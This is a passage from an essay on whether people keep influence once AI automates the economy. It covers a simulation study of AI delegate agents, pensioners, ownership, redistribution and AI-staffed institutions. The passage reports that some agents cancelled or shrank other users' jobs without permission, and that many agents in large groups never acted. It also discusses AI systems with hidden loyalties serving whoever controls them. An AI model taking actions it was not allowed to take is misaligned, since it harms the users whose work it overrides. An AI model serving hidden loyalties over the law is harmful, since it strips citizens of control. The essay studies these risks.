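Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could keep up with an automated economy by having AI delegates represent them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a similar arrangement by giving each of several simulated users a separate AI agent and making the agents share a limited resource. In all four settings, the group did worse with separate agents than with a single agent acting for everyone.

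In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%, and those that couldn't achieved 7%. Many agents in large groups did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. Agents running on some other companies' models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission.

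In another setting, patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic. Better instructions solved most of this problem. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, after the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, use information from other callers, and book before ending the call.

These were small simulations in which the users had no real power to lose, but they suggest that giving everyone a loyal delegate isn't enough, because the delegates also need rules for dealing with one another. Letting one agent decide for everybody would be easier, but whoever controlled that agent would have a great deal of power over everyone else.

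### Owners, pensioners and voters

The most common reply to the dependence argument is that people don't have to be useful to have influence. They could own the machines, receive a share of the wealth through taxes, or vote for governments that look after them.

Pensioners are good evidence that institutions can serve people whose work they don't need. They do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. But pensioners also live among workers, soldiers and officials whom the state needs, and who would object if it abandoned their parents. If machines did everything, everyone would be in the position of pensioners, and there would be no such workers to defend them.

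On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution rich and powerful and then lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of them stayed rich for generations, and plenty of people would happily accept that kind of relative disempowerment.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gives a more worrying reason why owners might not be safe. He imagines a lightly regulated economy in which every AI does exactly what the market rewards. A firm can grow by using what remains of its earnings:

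retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − worn-out equipment − taxes

Every payment to a human owner leaves a firm with less money for growth. Pueyo therefore expects firms owned by nobody, or only by other firms, to outcompete those that pay human owners, which would leave the rich no safer than anyone else.

How quickly this would happen depends on how much the owners take. If a firm's growth rate is proportional to the share of earnings it keeps, then by the time a firm that pays its owners nothing has grown 10,000-fold, one that pays out 5% will still have grown about 6,300-fold. One that pays out half will have grown only 100-fold. In a very rich economy, 5% might support everyone in comfort. A government could also tax all firms equally, so that none gained by refusing to support people. Pueyo's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his assumption that governments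 don't intervene.

Redistribution would solve the economic problem but make the political one more serious, because a government that supported everyone would gain power over them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers who live on taxes need their citizens to be productive and cooperative, and that this dependence is reversed when citizens live on payments from the state.

Alaska has tried a small version of this, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans can still vote out politicians who cut the dividend, so this income ultimately depends on their votes.

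An election changes who governs only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result. Today these are people, and many of them would refuse to serve a government that ignored it. If AI systems did their jobs, voters would have to rely on those systems to obey the law even when the people running them ordered them to break it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI that obeys the law in this way. Such AI would keep votes effective after people's labour had lost its value, but citizens would need a way to check that the systems had no hidden loyalties, and nobody yet has a reliable test.
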